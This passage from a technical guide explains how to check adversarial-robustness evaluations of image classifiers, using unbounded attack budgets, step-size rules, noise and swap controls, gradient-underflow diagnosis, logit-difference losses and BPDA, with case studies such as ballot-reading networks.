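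Evaluators can also remove the randomness. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing it to a single value and checking that the attack then succeeds. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a variant that fixes several draws in advance and takes a majority vote. Both methods make the model deterministic, so the target is zero again unless the model gives every image the same answer. A fixed draw may make the example model choose its random answer, and if that answer is the same for every image, the model's accuracy stays at 10%. Trying several fixed values guards against this.

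Fixing the randomness can also expose a weak attack at small budgets. When Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure, a diffusion defence, its accuracy was 88% with new noise each time but 67% with the same noise throughout. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a study in which the accuracy of diffusion defences fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness.

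### Models that may abstain

Some defences can reject inputs they flag as suspicious instead of labelling them. If rejection counts as an error, the ordinary proof applies. If it counts as a success for the defence, the attacker needs an image that the model accepts and labels wrongly.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, show how much results can differ under the two rules. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, a defence called CCAT had 75.50% robust accuracy when rejecting an altered image did not count as an error. But for 99.30% of test images, it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02. If rejections counted as errors, its robust accuracy would be at most 0.7% at a budget of 0.02. Chen and colleagues propose a compromise that penalises rejecting a slightly altered image more than rejecting a heavily altered one.

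With an unbounded budget, accuracy should fall to zero under all of these rules. The attacker can replace a cat photograph with an unmodified dog photograph that the model accepts and labels "dog". The defence could stop this only by rejecting ordinary dog photographs, which would make it useless for dogs. Unbounded PGD may still leave accuracy high if it produces noisy images that the model rejects, but then the attack has failed because it was not designed to evade the rejection mechanism.

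The exceptions are models that accept almost nothing. A model that accepts only frogs keeps up to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when rejection does not count as an error. The result for a model that rejects every image depends on how the evaluation treats unmodified images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also requires a correct answer on the original image, so this model scores 0%. The error formulas for attacked images in *GAT* (2019) and *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) count an error only when the model accepts an image and gets it wrong. A model that rejects everything therefore makes no errors under attack, so the evaluator also has to check its accuracy on unmodified images.

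If rejection carries no penalty, the grey-image ceiling at ε = 0.5 also disappears, because the model can reject the grey image. In Risse and colleagues' MNIST sample, digits of different classes are at least 0.88 apart under ℓ∞. A model that accepted only the sampled digits, labelled them correctly and rejected every other image would therefore keep 100% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

Tramèr proves that if a model withstands changes of size ε when it can reject images without penalty, one can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of size ε/2 at least as often. When the original model rejects an image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the original accepts, and returns the label the original gives it. The search is too slow to use in practice, but the result implies that the grey-image ceiling applies to abstaining models at ε = 1 instead of 0.5.

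### Secret keys

Some defences, such as AI-Guardian, depend on a key that the attacker doesn't know. For any fixed key, the model is still a function from images to labels, so the existence proof still holds. The attacker doesn't need the key for the swap, because any working model will label an ordinary dog photograph as a dog. If the model keeps some accuracy under unbounded PGD without the key, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

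A key that changes with every query is a form of randomness, so the floor for randomised classifiers applies. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets of this kind in a white-box evaluation if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the model. Meeting these conditions can make an adversarial example harder to find, but it doesn't mean that none exists.

### Inputs that must keep their function or meaning

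In malware detection, the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless. Carlini and colleagues note that the size of the change may not matter here, but the altered program must still do its damage. If the attacker replaced it with a calculator app, the detector would be correct to label it harmless. Text attacks have a similar limit if the altered sentence must keep its meaning. If an attacker rewrites a bad film review as a good one, a classifier that changes its label has not made an error.

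Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x. Accuracy under an unlimited search is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the correct label to every input in A(x). This can be anything from zero to the model's ordinary accuracy. A perfect malware detector would keep 100% accuracy, since every program in A(x) is still malware.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives an example in which flipping any one of certain bits in a string changes its correct label. If the evaluation keeps the original label, an attacker who may flip one bit can make even a perfect classifier fail. Requiring the attacker to preserve the true label would rule out those flips, and the perfect classifier would never fail.

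Evaluators can still check part of such an attack by lifting the restriction for one run. If a malware attack works on a list of program features and may change all of them freely, it can copy the features of a harmless program, so every malicious program should pass as harmless. If any are still detected, the search has a fault. The run does not test the separate step that keeps the program working.

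### Fog, snow and other attack families

Many attacks apply one kind of distortion instead of changing pixels freely. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that optimise the pattern of simulated fog, the brightness and direction of snowflakes, or the shape of a striped texture called Gabor noise. No amount of fog can turn a chosen cat photograph into a chosen dog photograph, so the swap argument fails and accuracy need not reach zero.

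In their benchmark, Kang and colleagues set the largest distortion at the point where an adversarially trained model's accuracy falls below 25%, or where the images start to confuse people. They state that accuracy "can remain non-zero" when the second limit applies. The table gives the best accuracy that adversarial training against each attack achieved on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | Quarter of largest size | Half of largest size | Largest size |
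|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |
| Snow | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% |
| Gabor noise | 66.2% | 44.7% | 14.6% |
| JPEG | 72.8% | 34.8% | 1.1% |

Quadrupling the fog lowered the model's accuracy by less than four percentage points. If the attack could produce any image, 64.7% accuracy at unlimited strength would prove that the search had failed. Fog can't, so it may leave enough of the picture visible for the model to classify it, or the search may be weak, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

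The JPEG attack is different because it changes the frequency coefficients used to reconstruct a JPEG image. Every image has these coefficients, so an attacker with a large enough budget can turn any image into almost any other, apart from rounding. Zero accuracy is therefore a sensible target again, and measured accuracy had already fallen to 1.1%.

If a family of attacks can't produce every possible image, accuracy under it still has a ceiling if its strongest setting erases the original. For example, if maximum fog turned every photograph into the same white rectangle, the grey-image argument would apply to that rectangle, and accuracy on 100 equally common classes could not exceed 1%.

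## How to run the test

Some attack settings, especially the step size and the starting point, make little difference at a budget of 8/255 but matter a great deal in an unbounded-attack test. With the wrong settings, an attack can fail against a model that doesn't mask its gradients, or reduce a model's accuracy to 0% even if the gradient contributes nothing.

### The procedure

1. Run the attack on an undefended model and correct it until accuracy falls to about zero.
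2. Check that every attacked image has pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Attack the defended model at the claimed budget, then at larger budgets through 0.5 to 1, and increase the step size in proportion.
4. Record the smallest successful change for each image.
5. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
6. Run two controls, one that uses only random noise and one that starts from an image of another class.
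7. Plot accuracy against the budget, up to the budget where accuracy reaches zero.

For PGD under the ℓ∞ distance, the main loop looks like this:

```
for ε in 8/255, 16/255, 32/255, 64/255, 128/255, 1:
    for each test image x with true label y:
        x′ = x
        for step = 0 to N:
            if model(x′) ≠ y: record success and distance D(x, x′); stop
            x′ = x′ + (ε/10) · sign(gradient of the loss at x′)
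            x′ = clip x′ to [x − ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]
    accuracy(ε) = share of test images without a success at this ε
```

The loop stops at the first error, so it suits only deterministic models.

The list of budgets should be denser where accuracy changes quickly. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that value. A sweep that jumped from 0.3 to 1 would give the same accuracy at 1 but would not show that the drop happens just after 0.3.

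Carrying each adversarial example forward to larger budgets gives a better estimate of robustness, but the resulting curve can hide a failed test. Suppose an attack fools the model on every image at a budget of 64/255 but, because of a badly chosen step size, on only 80% of them at a budget of 1. The carried-forward curve shows 0% accuracy at both budgets, while the separate runs show 0% and 20%. Evaluators should therefore keep the separate results as well.

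Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks by counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 90, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 10%. For the unbounded-attack test, however, each attack needs its own result, because a strong attack could hide the failure of a broken one in a combined result.

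A few hundred images are usually enough. If an attack fails on 3% of images, a random sample of 100 will contain no such images about 5% of the time, and a sample of 300 will almost always contain at least one.

### Checking the attack and the pixel range first

An undefended model is an easy target for the attack. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images after ordinary training, and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 cut this to 3.5%. An attack that leaves an ordinarily trained network with 60% accuracy at that budget almost certainly has a fault, which the evaluator can look for without the complications of a defence.

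The undefended model should resemble the defended one as closely as possible. Carlini and colleagues point out that defences often include components that are not meant to provide security, such as a layer that compensates for a side effect of the defence. They suggest removing only the protective components and attacking what is left. If the model still appears robust, the remaining components are probably interfering with the attack. They also recommend trying a newly designed attack on defences that other researchers have already broken, or on models built to be insecure.

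The test can wrongly fail or wrongly pass if the attack doesn't clip pixels to the range the network uses. If the network takes values from −1 to 1 but the attack clips them to between 0 and 1, the attack can only produce pixels in the brighter half of the range. It may fail the test just because it can't turn a white image black at any budget. If the attack doesn't clip at all, it may reduce accuracy to 0% by using pixel values such as 1.7, which no image can contain.

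It is simplest to put the rescaling inside the model, so that the attack always handles values from 0 to 1. The evaluator can then save each attacked image in an ordinary image format, load it again and classify it. Saving the image this way rounds its pixel values, which Maho and colleagues recommend after a white-box attack. It also exposes invalid pixel values, because the file can't store them.

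### Matching the step size to the budget

Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with steps of 2/255, which suits their budget of 8/255. But 20 such steps move a pixel by at most 40/255, so an attack that starts from the unmodified image produces the same result at ε = 64/255 and ε = 255/255.

Moving a pixel across the full range from 0 to 1 takes 128 steps of 2/255, since 127 steps cover only 254/255. It takes more if the gradient's sign changes along the way, because each backward step cancels a forward one.

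Their MNIST settings have the same limitation. The standard attack there uses 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a pixel by 0.4. With those settings, raising ε to 0.5 would not let PGD turn a black-and-white digit grey.

This mistake is easy to make because attack software usually has separate settings for the budget and the step size. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a library of attacks, lists the maximum perturbation, step size, number of steps and random start as independent options. An evaluator who raises only the maximum perturbation gets a larger nominal budget with the same short steps.

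Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran into this problem while attacking networks over a wide range of budgets. With some standard step sizes, the change their attack made stayed well below ε. They derived a replacement by treating the attack as a random walk, in which each pixel moves up or down by chance. After T steps of size η, a typical pixel in such a walk has moved about η√T. They chose η so that the pixel that moves farthest should reach the budget:

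η = 2ε / (√T · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d))

Here d is the number of pixel values the attack may change, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The factor of 2 is a safety margin. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d) is about 3.41. With 20 steps and a budget of 1, the formula gives a step of about 0.13. For an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding step is 2ε/√T. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that real gradients almost certainly don't behave like a random walk, but they found the rule useful.

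Setting the step size to a simple fraction of the budget also works. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared steps from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at large budgets, using 150 steps and the best of 10 random starts. A step of ε/10 performed best on average under ℓ∞, and ε/4 was best or close to best under ℓ2. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses ε/4 under ℓ∞ with 20 steps, the same ratio as 2/255 to 8/255.

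| Step rule under ℓ∞ | Step at ε = 1 | Steps needed to cross the full range | Largest possible change in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2/255 | 0.008 | 128 | 0.157 |
| ε/10 | 0.100 | 10 | 1 |
| Godfrey and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 0.131 | 8 | 1 |
| ε/4 | 0.250 | 4 | 1 |

The evaluator also has to check the number of steps, because an attack that can cross the range may still fail to find an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues say that the number required generally grows in proportion to the budget and shrinks in proportion to the step size. They report that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1 on the 0–255 scale. A budget of 255/255 is about 32 times larger, so an attack with the same step size might need 3,200 to 32,000 steps. Increasing the step size along with the budget avoids most of the extra steps.

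A practical check is to double the number of steps and see whether the model misclassifies more images. If accuracy drops from 12% to 5%, for example, the first run was too short. It can also help to plot the loss for a single image, because a loss that oscillates without improving overall may mean the step size is too large.

The number of steps required varies widely. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, and *Keep It Real* used 400 for its large-budget attack on defences that compress images. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) shows how to skip many of the thousands of steps that a strong PGD attack may need, without weakening the attack. If the step size is fixed and the model is deterministic, PGD can return to an image it has already visited. It then repeats the same loop, so the evaluator can stop.

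### Starting points and the noise control

PGD can start from the unmodified image or from a random point within the budget. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, describes both as standard. At small budgets, a random start is usually better. Carlini and colleagues say random starts can help an attack avoid gradient masking around the original image, and that using at least 10 starting points has proved effective.

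At a budget of 1, the random start destroys most of the picture before the attack has computed a gradient. The usual method adds a random number between −1 and 1 to every pixel value and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.8 then has a 10% chance of becoming 0, a 40% chance of becoming 1, and otherwise takes a random value in between. Whatever the original values, half end up at exactly 0 or 1, and the other half are uniformly random. At a budget of 8/255, the random start changes each value by at most 0.031, so the picture stays easy to recognise.

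The starting image still contains a faint trace of the original, because bright pixels turn white more often than dark pixels do. Drawing it uniformly from all permitted images instead would remove this trace.

The classifier may give nearly all of these noisy images the same label. If that label is "frog", random noise alone reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, and PGD only has to get the frog images misclassified to reach 0%. With several random starts, noise may cause some of those errors too. The 0% would be correct, but it would be little evidence that PGD can follow the model's gradient, as it must at 8/255, where noise rarely works.

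Two controls separate the effect of the noise from that of the gradient. One starts the attack from the unmodified image. The other uses noise without gradient steps, with the same budget, number of starting points and scoring rule as the full attack. The table gives invented results for a test with ten balanced classes at a budget of 1.

| PGD from a random start | Noise alone | PGD from the unmodified image | Interpretation |
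|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | The gradient steps work without help from the noise |
| 0% | 10% | 70% | The noise did most of the work |
| 0% | 85% | 0% | The gradient steps did nearly all the work |
| 40% | 10% | 70% | The gradient steps undid some of the noise's successes |

The result in the last row is possible only if the evaluation scores the final image and leaves out earlier misclassifications. A correct implementation would count the misclassified starting image as a successful attack.

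The gradient may be exactly zero at the unmodified image, even though it is useful nearby. Starting the attack from a small random offset, such as 1/255 per pixel, often solves this problem without replacing the picture with noise. The evaluator can keep the offset at that size for every budget and let the gradient steps make the larger changes.

Random noise is also a useful control at the claimed budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest taking about a hundred images and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each. Each time a change fools the model, the search continues with only smaller changes. If noise fools the model on an image where PGD failed, that is a warning sign, even when unbounded PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

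### The swap control

The swap control uses the same replacement as the existence proof. The evaluator replaces each test image x with an image z that the model gives a label other than x's true one. If accuracy is above 0%, the evaluation code has a fault. It may be scoring the wrong images or passing the originals to the model.

The control becomes more informative when the evaluator searches back from z towards x. The images on the straight line between them are blends:

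x′ = (1 − t) · x + t · z

At t = 0 the blend is x, which the model labels correctly, and at t = 1 it is z, whose label counts as wrong for this test. The label changes from correct to wrong somewhere between them. A binary search tests the midpoint, keeps the half that still has one correct end and one wrong end, and repeats.

Suppose x and z are 0.8 apart under ℓ∞ and the model's label changes at t = 0.35. The blend at that point is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 from the original, so the model has an adversarial example at about that distance. Halving the interval eight times locates the change to within 0.8/256, or about 0.003, which is less than one level on the 0–255 scale. The search uses only the model's labels, so it works even when the gradients are useless.

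Starting from the nearest suitable z often gives a smaller distance, but not always the smallest, because the model's answer may change several times along a line and another direction may give a shorter distance. Stronger methods continue searching from the crossing point. The Boundary Attack, which Carlini and colleagues recommend as a label-only attack, moves along the border between a correct and a wrong answer while reducing the distance to the original. They report that it often rivals the best white-box attacks but needs many more queries.

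The evaluator can plot the distances from the swap control as a second accuracy-perturbation curve beside the PGD curve. If the swap search fools the model on 70% of images within a budget of 0.3 and PGD does so on only 50%, PGD has missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the images at that budget. This comparison provides a reference at budgets too small for the grey-image and replacement arguments to apply.

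### Fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD searches within a fixed budget, so the two types of attack need different summaries of their results.

For PGD, the natural result to report is accuracy at each budget. For a minimum-distance attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance, because the success rate should always be 100%. A search that starts from a swapped image, for example, has succeeded before its first step. Reporting "100% success" for such an attack therefore gives no information about the model. The mean or median distance to an adversarial example is informative, and so is the full curve.

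A minimum-distance attack produces the whole curve in one run. Suppose it fools five images at distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.30. Accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.04, because three images needed a larger change, and 0% from 0.30 onwards. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search over budgets for each image. Eight runs per image can narrow the range from 0–1 to a width of 1/256. The search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at larger ones, so the evaluator still needs a separate run at a budget of 1.

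The distance from a single large-budget run of PGD is a poor estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With a limit of 1, nothing in PGD keeps it close to the original image. If it starts from a correctly classified image and takes steps of 0.1, the first adversarial example it finds will be at least 0.1 away, even if one exists at 0.02, unless clipping limits every pixel's movement.

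If a minimum-distance attack fails on some images, the evaluator should report their share. Leaving them out of the mean distance makes the model look easier to fool than it was for that attack. The failures may not change the median at all, because it depends only on images near the middle of the ranking. If the attack fails on 16% of images, the median can look normal even though the attack has failed the test.

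### The half-distortion measure

Maho and colleagues' *ROBIC* summarises a curve with one number, the half-distortion, which is the distance at which a model's accuracy falls to half its value on unmodified images. For a model with 80% accuracy on unmodified images, this is the distance at which accuracy reaches 40%. Dividing by the initial accuracy separates robustness from how well the model classifies unmodified images.

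Distance is measured in pixel levels out of 255, so changing every pixel value by 3 levels gives a distance of 3. For a fair measure of the half-distortion, the attack settings are chosen separately for each image to find the smallest change that fools the network. With enough computation, PGD and two other white-box attacks gave the same half-distortion for an EfficientNet network.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, a standard ResNet-50 had 77.9% ordinary accuracy and a white-box half-distortion of 0.10. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a lower ordinary accuracy of 60.8% but a half-distortion of 2.56, so the attacker needed changes about 25 times as large to fool it on half the images it had classified correctly.

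Maho and colleagues found that accuracy in their experiments closely followed an exponential curve:

accuracy at distance D = initial accuracy × 2^(−D / half-distortion)

The fit explained about 99% of the variation on average. But an exponential curve never reaches zero, whereas true robust accuracy must do so by a distance of 255 in these units. The half-distortion also gives little information about the images that are hardest to attack. Two attacks can have the same half-distortion even if one eventually fools the model on every image and the other never fools it on the last 10%, so the evaluator still has to extend the measured curve to zero.

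### A passing curve

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, report a curve that passes the test. Their defence is a form of adversarial training that sets a smaller limit on changes to pixels that have little influence on the model's answer. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 83.42%. The last column of the table gives the most that a pixel's value could differ from the unmodified image if the attack used steps of 2/255.

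| Budget | Measured robust accuracy | Farthest movement in 20 steps of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 43.65% | 8/255 |
| 16/255 | 10.70% | 16/255 |
| 32/255 | 0.49% | 32/255 |
| 64/255 | 0% | 40/255 |
| 255/255 | 0% | 40/255 |

Accuracy falls at each step and reaches zero well before the attacker can turn every image grey. By linear interpolation, it drops to half its initial value at a budget of about 8.5/255. If accuracy followed the exponential pattern that Maho and colleagues found on ImageNet, halving every 8.5/255, it would be about 23% at 16/255. The measured accuracy is half that, so this network's accuracy falls faster than the ImageNet pattern.

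Zhang and colleagues list a step size of 2/255 and a random start among their training settings, but don't give either for this test. If the attack used the same step size and started from the unmodified image, its runs at 64/255 and 255/255 were identical, and the second added no evidence. If it used a random start, then before the first gradient step the images at 255/255 were mostly noise, and at 64/255 the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.25. The 0% results count as successes either way, but a reader can't tell how much the gradient contributed.

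Another of their checks suggests that the step was small. One step of PGD left accuracy at 76.31%, about 7 percentage points below accuracy on unmodified images. A single full-sized step of 8/255 took one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from 79.4% to 51.7%, a drop of almost 28 points. The networks differ, but such a large gap between the two drops is easier to explain if the PGD step moved each pixel by much less than 8/255. In that case, the 20-step attack also made larger changes to the images than the one-step attack did.

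To interpret the curve fully, a reader would need the step size at each budget, the starting point, the number of restarts and the accuracy under noise alone at 64/255 and 255/255. Zhang and colleagues tried random sampling on the images that survived PGD and found no adversarial examples, but they used only 100 samples per image. Athalye and colleagues recommend 100,000 or more.

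## Finding out why accuracy stays above zero

When a model keeps some accuracy under an unbounded attack, checking the attack's saved results for signs of a fault before running a new attack saves time.

| Suspected cause | Symptom | Confirming measurement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or too small steps | The loss is still rising at the last step | Largest pixel change, and accuracy after doubling the steps | More or larger steps |
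| Attack returns its last image | Accuracy goes up and down between steps | Misclassified images earlier in the run | Keep the best image |
| Wrong clipping | Pixels stop short of black or white, or go beyond them | Smallest and largest pixel values reached | Clip to the range the network uses |
| Zero gradients | Some images never change | Largest gradient entry is exactly 0 | A loss based on logit differences |
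| Non-differentiable component | An error message, or zero gradients under every loss | Gradient before and after each component | BPDA |
| Randomness | The same image gives different losses | Spread of the loss over repeated runs | EOT |
| Gradients of the wrong sign | Black-box attacks do better | Loss after a small step along the gradient and one against it | BPDA around the misleading component |

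### Faults in the attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six automatic checks for faulty attacks. One detects attacks that stop too early. It records the best loss reached so far at each step and flags the attack if the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.

The check raised an alarm on every test image when applied to a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. The original evaluation used 10 attack steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.03. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%.

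APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, APGD with cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD with the same loss on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and extremely large steps worked best against them.

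An attack can also find an adversarial example and then lose it, because the next step may change the image so that the model classifies it correctly again. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In their re-run of one evaluation, this flaw hid successes on 33% of the images.

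The evaluator can test the clipping and the step size without the model by replacing the gradient with +1 at every pixel. An unbounded attack should turn every image white, and with −1 it should turn every image black. If either test fails, the fault is in the attack.

### Why cross-entropy gradients become zero

Most attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true class. This loss can fail when the model is very confident. Take a model with two classes, and let m be the margin by which the true class's logit z₁ exceeds the other logit z₂. The probabilities are

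p₁ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) and p₂ = e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇L = (p₁ − 1) ∇z₁ + p₂ ∇z₂

In exact arithmetic, p₁ − 1 equals −p₂, so the gradient is p₂ (∇z₂ − ∇z₁). As the model becomes more confident, p₂ shrinks, but this doesn't change the signs of the gradient's components. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only those signs, so a small gradient would not weaken the attack.

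However, computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and the two terms become zero at different margins. The next number after 1 that this format can hold is 1 + 2⁻²³, so the sum 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to exactly 1 once e⁻ᵐ is 2⁻²⁴ or less, which happens at a margin of 24 × ln 2, or about 17. At that margin and above, p₁ is stored as 1 and the true-class term is exactly zero.

The other term, p₂, stays nonzero at larger margins because the format can hold numbers as small as 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Anything below half of that rounds to zero, so p₂ becomes zero at a margin of 150 × ln 2, or about 104. Some processors treat every number below 2⁻¹²⁶ as zero, which lowers this threshold to about 87.

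Suppose that at one pixel ∇z₁ is +0.5 and ∇z₂ is +0.2. The correct direction is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the attack should darken the pixel. At margins between about 17 and 104, only the +0.2 term is left, so the attack brightens the pixel. Above 104, it doesn't change the pixel.

The same calculation gives the thresholds for other number formats:

| Number format | True-class term becomes zero | Other term becomes zero |
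|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 104.0 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 745.1 |

Switching to 64 bits therefore helps, but a sufficiently confident model can still lose the true-class term.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, identified floating-point errors as one reason gradient attacks overestimate robustness. They also pointed out that underflow, the rounding of tiny numbers to zero, does not explain every case.

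A quick way to confirm the problem is to divide all the logits by the same constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the margins. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* applied this to a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective at the original scale but found many more adversarial examples after the division.

### Losses based on logit differences

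A more general repair is to skip the probabilities and maximise the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true one:

L = max(wrong logits) − true logit

This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. With two classes, its gradient is ∇z₂ − ∇z₁ (−0.3 in the example above), no matter how large the margin is.

A model whose logits are all extremely small could still cause underflow. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss prevents this by dividing the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 30 and the next two have 20 and 10, the loss is −10/20 = −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss.

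Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits at every step so that the gap between the top two is 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the gap that makes the most important part of the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is the rescaled gap. The best gap is about 1.28, but the gradient there is only 4% larger than at a gap of 1. The new scaling also added little in the paper's experiments. On one large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 65.95% with it and 65.96% with the simpler rule.

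Changing the attack's loss usually makes only a small difference, so a large difference is a warning sign. Yu and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. On 14 of them, switching from cross-entropy to a plain logit difference changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. On the remaining model, a ResNet-18, the switch lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 40.07%.

Logit-based losses can also fail. The DLR loss can break down if a model gives nearly equal scores to all classes, because its denominator is close to zero. A plain difference between two logits can steer the attack in the wrong direction if one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, a problem known as imbalanced gradients.

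### The ballot-reading classifiers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* diagnoses a failed test in detail. The researchers trained six kinds of model to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned US ballots. The models were a linear classifier, three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two transformers (CaiT and Twins). None had any defence against adversarial examples.

Each greyscale image had 40 × 50 pixels. One training set contained 42,679 clearly filled or empty bubbles, and a second added 423,703 artificial marks that were harder to classify. The researchers attacked each model with APGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that it had classified correctly, at budgets from 4/255 to 255/255.

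At 255/255, the linear classifier and the transformers fell to 0% accuracy under either loss, but five of the six convolutional networks stayed above 0% under cross-entropy. The table shows accuracy under cross-entropy first, then under the logit difference.

| Network | Training images | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Clear bubbles | 100% / 100% | 100% / 58.4% | 50.0% / 0% |
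| SimpleCNN | With harder marks | 82.5% / 82.4% | 49.8% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% |
| VGG-16 | With harder marks | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 45.3% / 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear bubbles | 100% / 100% | 100% / 50.0% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet-20 | With harder marks | 30.4% / 0% | 64.5% / 0% | 64.4% / 0% |

The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on three of the models and checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly zero. On the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, it was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images, which matches the model's 100% accuracy at every budget. On the SimpleCNN trained on the same data, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones, which matches its 50% accuracy.

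The ResNet-20 trained with harder marks had zero gradients at the first step for 179 of 1,000 images. A momentum attack, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones, left the network's accuracy at 16.6% at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. This is roughly the accuracy one would expect if the attack never changed the images with zero gradients.

The researchers traced the zeros to the last layer by recalculating two examples by hand. One mark had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a margin of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. A similar mark had a margin of only 36.6 and a nonzero gradient, even though its true-class term was zero by the thresholds above. The first mark's margin lies between 87 and 104, so its remaining term becomes zero only if the computer rounds the smallest numbers that the 32-bit format can hold to zero.

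VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0% at a perturbation budget of 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. Zero gradients at the start do not explain this rise. *Busting the Paper Ballot* attributes it to the difficulty of estimating gradients on these data. APGD's large first step may also contribute. At 255/255, that step can turn every pixel with a nonzero gradient black or white, and the network may then classify the image correctly with such confidence that the next gradient is zero.

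The denominator of the DLR loss requires a third logit, which two-class models don't have, so the researchers removed the denominator. Accuracy at 255/255 then fell to 0% for every model. At 8/255, the new loss greatly changed the accuracy of only one of the five networks that had failed the test, the ResNet-20 trained with harder marks. The other four had nearly the same accuracy under both losses.

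### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

If the gradient is still zero with a logit-based loss, or the software can't compute one, the model probably contains a component without a usable derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.62 and 0.64 both become 0.6, so the gradient is zero.

BPDA gets around the rounding in four steps:

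1. Run the image through the real model, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient backwards from the loss to the output of the rounding step.
3. Replace the derivative of the rounding step with that of a similar smooth function. Rounding barely changes the image, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, is close enough.
4. Pass the result back to the original image, take a PGD step and repeat.

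If the gradient at the rounded value of 0.6 is +0.3, BPDA also uses +0.3 for the original value of 0.62. Four steps of 0.01 bring the pixel to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, so the classifier finally receives a different input.

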